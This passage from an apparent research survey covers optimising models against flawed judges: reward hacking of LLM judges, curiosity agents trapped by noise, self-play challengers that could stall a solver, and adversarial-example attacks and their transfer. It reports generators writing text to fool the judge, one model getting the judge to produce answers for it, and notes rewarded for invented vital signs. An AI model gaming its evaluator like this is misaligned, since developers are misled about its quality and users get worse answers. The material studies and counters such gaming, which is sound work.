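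Liu and colleagues then read about 100 responses from the best-scoring generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It was writing text aimed at the judge instead of doing what users had asked, and it used the same strategy throughout. The reference judge's instructions already included penalising such text, and several attempts to strengthen them failed. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs. There the small model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. The other two generators did not reach the same level.

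This is a problem for anyone who relies on a second judge to catch quirks of the first. The training judges in this study had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, and both the reference judge and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so a more independent judge might have caught the trick. Still, a developer who looked only at scores would have seen success on a benchmark whose judge took no part in training.

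Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary responses also did not predict which judge would be better to train against. One judge that scored without reasoning first agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the smaller reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the reference judge's scores fell for generators trained against the non-reasoning judge and rose for those trained against the reasoning judge.

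Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas in response to research questions taken from published papers. A judge compared each idea with the paper's abstract and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In one run the average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and was close to 1.0 by epoch 11. The reward rose because the model had stopped proposing ideas and was getting the judge to do so instead. The researchers discovered this by reading samples that had earned a 1.

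### Limiting the pressure

The simplest reply to the sceptics is to optimise less. In the example with finds and quirks, a designer could stop at 69 candidates, but nobody could find that number from the scores, because the average score of the chosen candidate keeps rising. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about training, where the best time to stop can't be identified without correct answers to check against. Stopping too early also misses real finds.

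A drift penalty doesn't avoid this difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the true reward level off earlier but didn't improve it at any given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 against their largest judge that scored immediately, and every run still ended in reward hacking.

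Choosing a stopping point usually takes some labels. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using a labelled sample of candidates to estimate how true value changes with the rank of the score, and using that estimate to limit the number of candidates. This works only if the sample contains the quirk. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the generator write responses with the grading criteria in view, then measured how probable those responses were without the criteria. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score. If this holds up elsewhere, it would be an easy way to decide when to stop.

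Yang and colleagues weaken the pressure to exploit any one error by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion is rewarded only some of the time. This adds no calls to the judge, and on science questions it raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

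### Repairing the judge

Designers can also retrain the judge on the generator's latest outputs and start again. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds of this, each covering an equal part of the distance:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The extra gain from k rounds is b · d · log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69 · b · d. Every round needs fresh labels and another training run. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

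A stronger judge costs more to run. Yang and colleagues didn't train against the one they used for evaluation because it costs 20 times as much per word as their training judge. A stronger judge also can't repair a bad rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge, judges who saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses. The trained model's responses had become more complete, as the rubric asked, but less accurate and less concise.

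Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 sets of instructions for their judge and settled on a panel of three models, two that debate the match and one that decides. They tested it on 177 ideas labelled by seven experts. A single judge had accepted 49% of the good ideas, and 85% of the ideas it accepted were good. The panel accepted no bad ideas but only 30% of the good ones, so most good ideas received no reward.

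The perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The panel's overall accuracy suggests that it accepted only about 17 of the 177 ideas, and a judge that was wrong about one acceptance in ten would still have a one-in-six chance of making no mistakes in 17. Human experts did find the trained model's ideas more novel, rating them 3.43 out of 5 against 2.83 for the untrained model, although it had picked each idea from ten of its own attempts.

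### Choosing which outputs experts check

Labels on a model's typical outputs seldom reveal a rare quirk. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, therefore ask which outputs experts should label before training begins. They prove a limit on the regret, which is how far the trained model falls short of one trained on the true reward:

regret ≤ C · V / 2β

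Here β is the weight on the drift penalty, and V is the variance of the repaired judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs that experts labelled. C measures coverage. If training could make some output 1,000 times as common as it is among the labelled samples, C is at least 1,000.

Their method, envelope sampling, minimises the worst-case C. It considers every reward function within a set distance of the current judge and finds the highest probability that training on any of them could give each output. Experts then label outputs sampled in proportion to these probabilities. In practice, the researchers train a model against the faulty judge, draw outputs from it, and keep a larger share of those it rarely produces.

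The test used notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, and GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physicians.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
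| Trained after labels on typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but training then improved quality by only 0.007. The reference was itself a language model, and Liu and colleagues showed how badly such a reference can fail.

In a second test, a model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the original model. This overstates the saving, since nobody would pay an expert to label the same answer twice. A fairer comparison is the error rate after 58 different answers had been labelled, which was 19.4% with envelope sampling and 36.9% without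 it.

The method requires an additional training run as well as the experts' time. Its guarantee also depends on the true reward lying within the chosen distance of the judge, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this usually can't be verified.

### When the error is what the designer wants

Under the sceptical argument, every quirk is a loss. In red teaming, that is true of quirks in the grader but not of quirks in the target. If the quirk in the first example were in the target, a tester would want the candidates that score 0.95, and strong selection would find them.

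Envelope sampling depends on the same effect. A model trained against a faulty judge is unfit for use, but its outputs are a good place for experts to look for the judge's mistakes.

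## Can the surprise be removed by learning?

A reward for surprise should fade as the judge learns. If the judge's error stays high however long it trains, the generator keeps earning rewards for something that teaches the judge nothing. People who favour rewarding surprise expect the error to fall in most cases, while sceptics expect training to steer the generator towards the cases where it doesn't. The oldest evidence comes from games and supports both expectations.

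### A television in a maze

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can teach an agent to avoid losing. In Breakout, for example, an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive will score well without any curiosity.

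Agents that predicted features from an inverse model outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that predicted the output of a fixed random network did so in 70%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator broke.

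Burda and colleagues explain that dying sends the agent back to the opening screen, which the judge already predicts well, so the agent learns to stay alive. Game designers, they suggest, also lay out new sights to lead players forward. Where a game's points have little to do with exploring, a curious agent can score lower than one playing at random, as happened in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

They then built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents that had only this reward never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward after much longer training.

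For example, suppose the judge's error in a new corridor is 1 and halves with each visit. The reward for visiting the corridor is then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and never totals more than 2. If each change of channel on the television gives a reward of 0.25, the television gives more than the corridor from the fourth visit on, and eight changes give a total of 2. Even a perfect judge would not help, because its remaining error would come entirely from the randomness of the picture. Burda and colleagues point out that errors caused by the judge's own limits create the same problem.

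They saw no such trap in the games themselves, but Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues found one in Bank Heist (*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, 2021). The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. A curious agent learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, which goes off at unpredictable times. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. Game scores can therefore make a trapped agent look like a good explorer, which weakens the evidence from the Atari comparison.

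### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's remedy from 1991 was to reward learning progress, so that a random picture would earn nothing:

r = error before the update − error after the update

However, the simplest version of this reward measures both errors on the same outcome, and a judge can get better at predicting an outcome it has just seen without learning anything general.

Suppose a judge forecasts a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each result. If it starts at 0.5 and the coin lands heads, the forecast moves to 0.55. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, so the agent earns about 0.05, but the expected error on the next flip rises from 0.25 to 0.2525. For this judge, "progress" is always 19% of the original error, so the agent still earns the old reward on a smaller scale.

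Measuring the second error on a fresh outcome removes this false progress, but the designer must then either store the earlier model and test it on that outcome or estimate its error. Outcomes also vary in difficulty, so a single one may look like progress just because it was easy. Averaging over many outcomes reduces this variation, but the average partly reflects what the judge was learning some time ago. A reward for progress also gives an agent little reason to enter a place for the first time, because no progress can be measured there until the judge has started to improve.

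### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues designed Learning Progress Monitoring to measure progress without storing the earlier model. It uses two networks. The dynamics model f predicts the next observation o′ from the current observation o and the action a. The system records the logarithm of its mean squared error:

ε = log MSE( o′, f(o, a) )

Because of the logarithm, halving an error counts the same whether it falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02.

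Each recorded error goes into a queue that holds only recent entries, together with the observation and action that produced it. At regular intervals the dynamics model trains on the agent's experience, and the second network, the error model g, trains on the queue. The errors in the queue come from before this update, so g learns how large an error the previous dynamics model would be expected to make in a given situation. The reward is the difference between that expected error and the new model's actual error:

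r = g(o, a) − ε

If the old model would have made an error of 0.4 in a corridor and the new one makes an error of 0.2, the agent's reward is log 2, or about 0.69. In front of the television, the expected and actual errors are the same on average, so the rewards average zero, although an easy picture gives a positive reward and a hard one gives a negative reward. The dynamics model has not yet trained on the outcome it is predicting, so the false progress in the coin example doesn't arise.

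Hou and colleagues connect this reward to information gain, which is how far the data D move a probability distribution over the model's parameters θ:

IG = KL( P(θ | D) ‖ P(θ) )

They assume that prediction errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The log-probability of the data is then a constant minus c times the log error, where c is half the number of observations, so a fall in log error is a rise in log-probability divided by c. The best-fitting parameters explain the data at least as well as the average parameters do after learning. The average log-probability before learning can't exceed the log of the average probability. Together these two facts give

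r ≥ IG / c

The inequality guarantees some reward whenever the model learns something. Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. This is too strong, because the inequality also allows a large reward when the model gains very little information. The proof also averages the earlier error over every model that was possible before learning, whereas the algorithm uses one previous network and averages over recent observations. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

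The maze in these experiments had three rooms and 2,176 positions. One version had no noise, one showed random pixels on a wall of the middle room, and one replaced the agent's view with a random photograph when it chose to stand still. Over ten runs of each version, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,348 positions, 7.6% more than with the next best method. They visited 1,434 with the noisy wall, 1,340 with the photographs, and about 1,269 with no noise, which was slightly fewer than with a method that rewards distance from places already visited. There is no obvious reason why noise should help an agent explore, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

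In the Atari tests, a random photograph also appeared when the agent stood still. Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. This noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left it almost unchanged in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that did best in ordinary Space Invaders lost its entire score when the noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

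### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

A designer can also estimate how much of the error will remain after training and reward only the rest. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, arrive at this by asking how much each step of training improves the judge on everything it has seen so far. When they add up these improvements over a whole run, most of the terms cancel. What remains for each visit is the error at the time minus the error on the same event at the end of training. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

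r = e(s, a) − c(s, a)

Here e is the judge's current error for action a in state s, and c is the critic's estimate of the error that will remain. The critic learns from the error left after each update. Setting c to zero gives Schmidhuber's first reward, and setting c to the error after a single update gives his reward for progress.

The test used a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The best forecast for a random pixel is 0.5, so the error in the right half can't stay below √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the judge's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

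| Reward | Error on the learnable half | Share of last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Random network distillation, using position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random, as expected from the coin example. The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the judge had learned the patterns, presumably because it is easier to learn how unpredictable a place is than to predict it.

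If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps returning and collects the data that correct the estimate. An overestimate can persist, because it removes the agent's reward for returning to a place where the judge could still learn. In this experiment, 30% of moves were random, which would have helped correct overestimates. The grid had no obstacles, and Bhaskara and Wang did not compare their method with ensembles or Learning Progress Monitoring.

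Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the judge estimate the noise itself. It predicts both the next screen and a variance σ², and the agent earns the squared error minus a multiple of σ². For each pixel, in the simplest version, the judge's training minimises

error² / 2σ² + ½ · log σ²

A high σ² reduces the penalty for an error, and the second term stops the judge from assigning a high σ² to everything. But for a given squared error, this expression is lowest when σ² equals that error, even if more training would reduce the error. So σ² measures noise only once the forecasts have stopped improving. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not cleanly separate noise from error that training could still reduce.

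When a television was added to Mario and Space Invaders, the agent that subtracted the noise did better than agents using ordinary prediction error or random network distillation. Without the television, agents using random network distillation and inverse-model features did better than that agent. In Bank Heist, subtracting the noise made the car explore more of the maze but score fewer points.

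Hou and colleagues compared several of these rewards in Mountain Car, a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In the noisy version, one control replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
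| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 91% | 13% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |

Learning Progress Monitoring held up best under noise, but without noise it covered 15 percentage points less than the ensemble. Its six-point lead with noise is weak evidence of an advantage, because its runs had a standard deviation of about 15 points.

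None of these methods checks whether what the judge learns is worth knowing. A television that repeats a long film is perfectly learnable, so an agent could earn a reward for progress while the judge memorises it. Lidayan and colleagues, who judge a bonus by the value of the information it brings in, also limit the damage that a poor one can do. Their agent earns the change in a score Φ that depends on everything it has seen:

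bonus = γ · Φ(now) − Φ(before)

The paper proves that if Φ never falls and has an upper limit, the bonus can't make a worse final policy look better than the best one. Once Φ has reached its limit, watching more television earns no further bonus.

### Questions that a solver can never master

A language model that writes questions for another can create its own noisy television. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to break real software and to repair it. The solver makes eight attempts at each bug, and s is the share that succeed. The challenger earns

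r = 1 − 1.8 · s

if some attempts succeed and others fail, −0.8 if all succeed or all fail, and −1 if the bug doesn't pass a set of validity checks. Allowing for chance in the eight attempts, the expected reward is highest when each attempt has about a one in four chance of succeeding.

A sufficiently capable challenger could hold the solver at that rate forever by making success depend on luck, for instance with a test that passes at random. Nothing the solver learned would change its success rate, so the challenger would keep its maximum reward while the solver stopped improving. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy because it works whatever the solver does. Requiring repeatable test results would not rule it out, because a challenger that can write any program could make the result depend on irrelevant details of the solver's answer, or hide a random fault in code too convoluted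 to understand.

The second strategy they describe needs no randomness. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the challenger can keep making the numbers longer as the solver improves. It can also chain tasks together. A solver that gets each of three tasks right 63% of the time gets all three right 25% of the time. Rewarding learning progress would not prevent this, because the solver does improve at each length of multiplication, even though it learns nothing else.

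Wei and colleagues present both strategies as theoretical and say a challenger may not find them in practice. They recommend basing the challenger's tasks on a large and varied body of real code and not letting training move it far from its original instructions. Their 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems described in ordinary language, which the self-play never used. It also did better than a model trained on human-written problems and tests.

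Rewarding the challenger for the solver's uncertainty seems to have contributed little to these gains. The results were almost as good when the challenger was rewarded only for producing valid bugs. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate measured over eight attempts is too noisy for the challenger to learn much from. The experiment is therefore better evidence for practising on real code than for rewarding uncertainty.

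### Taking the answers from documents

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, ground the questions in text. One model again plays both roles. As challenger, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. As solver, it has to answer without seeing the passage. If a share p of eight answers is correct, the challenger earns

r = exp( −( p(1 − p) − 0.25 )² / 0.02 )

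Four correct answers earn a reward of 1, and one earns 0.37. Unlike in *R-Zero*, p measures agreement with the document, so the solver's own mistakes can't be used as the reference answers.

Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves on 11 benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. In one comparison, a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions. The table shows average scores.

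| Base model | Before training | *R-Zero* | *Absolute Zero* | Fixed larger question-writer | *SPICE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

Later versions of the solver learned to answer questions that had been hard for earlier ones. Their success rate against a challenger frozen early in training rose from 55% to 85%, so learning had removed much of the original uncertainty. Later challengers wrote harder questions, which lowered a frozen solver's success rate from 55% to 35%, but this doesn't show whether the questions became more useful.

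The documents account for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, the average score was 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. The choice of reward mattered about as much. With the same documents, the average was 40.7 using the reward from *Absolute Zero*, 43.6 using the one from *R-Zero* and 44.9 using the one from *SPICE*. This suggests that the form of the reward can matter, though it doesn't contradict the result of Wei and colleagues, who removed the solver's success rate from the reward.

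Taking answers from documents doesn't ensure that a question is worth learning from. Some questions are multiple choice with four options, so a solver that can only guess will be right about twice in eight attempts, which earns the challenger a reward of 0.82. A question about an arbitrary detail that nobody could work out therefore earns nearly as much reward as a good problem, and the solver can master it only by memorising the answer.

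### Surprises that earlier findings already implied

AutoDiscovery's judge stays frozen, so the same finding can count as surprising more than once. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) tested how often this happens. Experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed hypotheses that the system had counted as surprising, each alongside the five most similar earlier findings. They judged that the earlier findings largely implied 30% of the 44 surprises in neuroscience and 25% of the 32 in social science.

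To correct for this, the researchers show the judge the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believes. This worked slightly better than showing it every earlier finding and used about an eighth as much text. A new result counts as a surprise only if it then moves the judge's average belief by at least 0.3. The 37.5% of surprises that proved spurious is a net figure. The correction removed 53.5% of the original surprises and added new ones equal to 16% of the original number, where the earlier findings had led the judge to expect the wrong result.

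Using the corrected surprise as the search reward barely changed how many corrected surprises the system found. The system still chose at random among the hypotheses it had proposed at each point, so the researchers changed that choice instead. They removed near-duplicates and any hypothesis on which earlier findings had moved the judge's belief by more than 0.2, then picked the remaining hypothesis least like anything already tested. The new search found about 41 more corrected surprises in 500 experiments, a gain of 31%. Removing duplicates during an otherwise unchanged search produced roughly half of that gain.

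Dropping hypotheses in this way can make the system miss valuable surprises. Suppose earlier findings raise the judge's belief in a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, but a test would show that it is false. The system would never run that test, even though the result would be a much more valuable surprise than most. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting. They also measured the gain with the same language model that supplied the beliefs, so we don't know whether experts would find the additional surprises new.

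### Retraining the judge as a test

The most direct test for any particular system is to retrain the judge on half of what the generator found and measure the judge's error on the other half. The second half must be kept out of training because a large network can memorise an hour of recorded static without getting better at predicting the next minute.

The researcher would then test the judge on tasks that did not come from the generator, and compare it with a copy trained on the same amount of ordinary data. If the judge's error drops on the held-out half but it does no better than the copy on these other tasks, the generator has probably found something narrow, such as longer and longer multiplications or a fault in that one judge. If the judge also beats the copy on the other tasks, the generator has found material that teaches the judge something more general. Liu and colleagues come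 closest to this test. They measured the solver on an earlier challenger's questions and on outside benchmarks, and compared it with a solver trained on another model's questions.

An error that doesn't fall is harder to interpret. The outcome may be random, or the judge may be too small or need more training. A larger judge can settle some of these cases by learning what the smaller one could not. If the larger judge also fails, randomness is more likely but not proven. For example, a television picture produced by a good pseudo-random number generator follows an exact rule, but no judge of practical size would learn to predict it.

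## Does a flipped answer come from the data or from one model?

A second check is to give the same inputs to another model, because retraining also removes faults that only one judge has. If the other model fails too, both may have missed a real pattern, or they may share a fault. Researchers have debated these two explanations longest for image classifiers, because small changes that fool one classifier often fool others.

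### How a small step changes a label

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration that makes a classifier change its answer, though a person would still give the old one. To build one, an attacker uses the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel's brightness on the classifier's loss (its measure of error). The attacker moves all the pixels a little in the direction that makes a wrong label t more likely:

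x′ = Π[ x − α · ∇ₓ L(f, x, t) ]

Here x is the image, f is the classifier, L is the loss and α is the step size. Π keeps the result within a set distance of the original, often by limiting each pixel's change to a few of its 256 brightness levels. The attacker usually repeats the step several times.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to flip a linear classifier's answer. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, each averaging +0.05 in pictures of dogs and −0.05 in pictures of cats, with random variation of about 1. Guessing the animal from one pixel is right only 52% of the time. A classifier that adds up the pixels and answers "dog" when the total is positive is right 94% of the time, because the total for a dog averages 50 and varies by about 32. Lowering every pixel by 0.1, a tenth of its normal variation, reduces the total by 100. The average dog then scores −50, and the classifier recognises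 only 6% of dogs.

This classifier has learned real differences between the pixels in cat and dog pictures. A second classifier trained on other pictures would add up the pixels in the same way, so the same change would fool both.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which prepares the classifier for the worst change an attacker could make:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

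θ stands for the classifier's weights, y for the right label and δ for any change within the limit. With the weights fixed, an attack looks for the δ that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and the two steps alternate. In the example, a classifier trained against shifts of 0.1 would have to ignore these pixels and rely on something larger, such as the shape of an ear. Giving up useful pixels costs accuracy. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, report 94.1% on ordinary test images for a network with standard training and 86.5% for one with adversarial training.

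### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many flipped labels come from patterns like those pixel averages. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image. With labels y of +1 and −1, they distinguish features that merely predict the label from features that still predict it after the worst allowed change:

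useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

In the example, the average pixel is a useful feature, since y · f(x) averages 0.05, but it isn't robust, since the worst change lowers that average to −0.05. Ordinary training rewards a model equally for using a useful feature whether or not it is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each training photograph a new label and altered it slightly until a trained classifier assigned it that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks badly labelled, with an obvious dog under "cat". They then trained a new classifier on this collection alone, and it scored 63.3% on ordinary photographs. If the alterations had exploited only the first classifier's quirks, the new one would have learned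 those quirks and scored around 10%, the rate for guessing.

In that version they chose the new labels at random. An attack towards "cat" may add a faint trace of something visibly cat-like, and a classifier could learn from that trace. To rule this out, they assigned labels by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for instance, got the same wrong label. Everything a person can see in these images is paired with the wrong label, so a classifier that relied on it would score close to zero on ordinary photographs.

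| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class set from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is strong evidence that some flips depend on patterns that hold for ordinary photographs but that people don't use. In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that resisted attacks fairly well, so the weakness depends on the data as well as the training method.

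Their account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns, an attack on those patterns should work on both. They trained five network designs on the altered photographs and found that the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by attacks built on the original network. This is the trend they predicted, though it rests on only five data points.

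Eric Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the alterations aren't needed, because a classifier can also learn from unaltered images that carry another model's mistaken labels. On this view, the experiment passes on what the first model had learned and reveals little about adversarial examples. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept most of this and use it to support their own view. A model may label a horse on grass "frog" because green backgrounds often go with frogs. A new model can learn that link from the mistake, and the link helps on ordinary photographs only because it is often true. Their answer seems right, since a model's errors can carry real patterns even when every label is wrong.

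### Examples that carry no pattern

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples carry no such pattern. To see how, suppose that in the pixel example, classifiers A and B each use a different random half of the 1,000 pixels and count each pixel twice. Both are right about 87% of the time, and the average dog scores 50 on each.

An attacker who lowers A's 500 pixels by 0.1 takes A's score for that dog from 50 to −50. B uses about 250 of the same pixels, so its score falls to 0 and its answer is no better than a guess. If the attacker also adds 0.1 to each of the 500 pixels that A doesn't use, A's score stays at −50. B then has as many raised pixels as lowered ones, so its score returns to 50. This combined attack exploits only A's quirk of using those particular pixels and leaves the real difference between cats and dogs intact.

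Nakkiran's attack does the same to real networks. Each step includes the gradients of ten other networks, fᵢ, which push back towards the right label y:

x′ = Π[ x − α · ( ∇ₓ L(f, x, t) + averageᵢ ∇ₓ L(fᵢ, x, y) ) ]

He tested the attack on a newly trained network that was not one of the ten, then repeated the experiment with altered photographs and labels shifted by a fixed rule.

| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Ordinary test accuracy after training on the altered images |
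|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% is expected if the altered images contain nothing useful beyond what people see. The new classifier had learned the visible classes under their shifted names, and it got those right 75.9% of the time.

Nakkiran also built a case in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple rule would still classify the images correctly after changes that move every pixel almost halfway from black to white. But after a network had fitted almost all of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes about ninety times smaller flipped its answers on nearly every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. Any network that memorised the same labels might acquire a similar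 weakness, so this kind of fault need not be unique to one model.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that Nakkiran's examples fit their trend because a new classifier learns nothing from the examples that don't transfer. The two sides therefore agree that both kinds of example are common and that the search method determines which kind turns up. A generator rewarded for fooling one judge will find a mixture, but if it is rewarded only when that judge's peers also stay correct, it will find mostly quirks of that judge.

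It is less settled whether the fragile patterns are useful beyond one way of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested fragile and robust patterns in networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. The robust patterns remained useful in these networks, but the fragile ones were of little use. They conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training. If so, transfer between two ordinary classifiers may show only that both learned from labels.

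Springer and colleagues took a classifier trained only on fragile patterns and tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust ones. It scored 21 to 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter control, with labels shifted by a fixed rule, it scored 11 to 14%. The effect is small, but it suggests that some fragile patterns are fragments of patterns people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

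### Whether people are swayed

If an alteration made for networks also affects people, a quirk of one network is an unlikely cause. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes three experiments with nearly 400 participants each. People looked at two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. Their choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than expected by chance. The limit on the change to each pixel ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and larger alterations had more effect. In one experiment the other version carried a mirror image of the same alteration, so distortion alone doesn't explain the preference.

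A separate experiment used larger changes and showed people the images only briefly. The changes raised their error rate by 4 to 9 points over a flipped control. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) had already found that people can often predict the label a machine will give such an image, although many of the images it used had obvious patterns.

People and networks evidently share some sensitivity to these alterations, but a change that reverses a network's answer barely shifts a person's. Veerabadran and colleagues also built the alterations against several networks at once, which favours patterns that many viewers respond to, so the result can't be extended to an attack on a single judge.

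### What makes an attack transfer

Recent work ties transfer to what the two models have in common. For example, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026) compared detectors of faked images and found that transfer depends on shared network design, pretraining and training data. Transfer depended more on design for one kind of attack and more on pretraining and data for another. A low transfer rate may therefore mean that the two models have little in common, not that the target is robust.

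*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers one explanation of why attacks transfer between models. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one partly activates others. An attack can exploit this overlap. When correlations in the data led separately trained networks to arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when the correlations were weaker and 5% when there were none. The overlap is a side effect of having too few dimensions and doesn't help to classify images. But correlations in the data can lead different networks to the same overlap, so an attack that exploits this fault can still transfer widely.

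Defending models against attack can make them more alike. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarially trained networks focus on the same meaningful parts of an image, and attacks built on one of them transfer well to others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers, even those with different designs, were sensitive to attack in overlapping regions, while ordinary classifiers had almost no such overlap. A plain attack transferred among the adversarially trained classifiers about as well as the best specialised method. Hardening several judges in the same way may therefore reduce the variety among them, even if it makes each one stronger.

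### Rewarding disagreement among solvers

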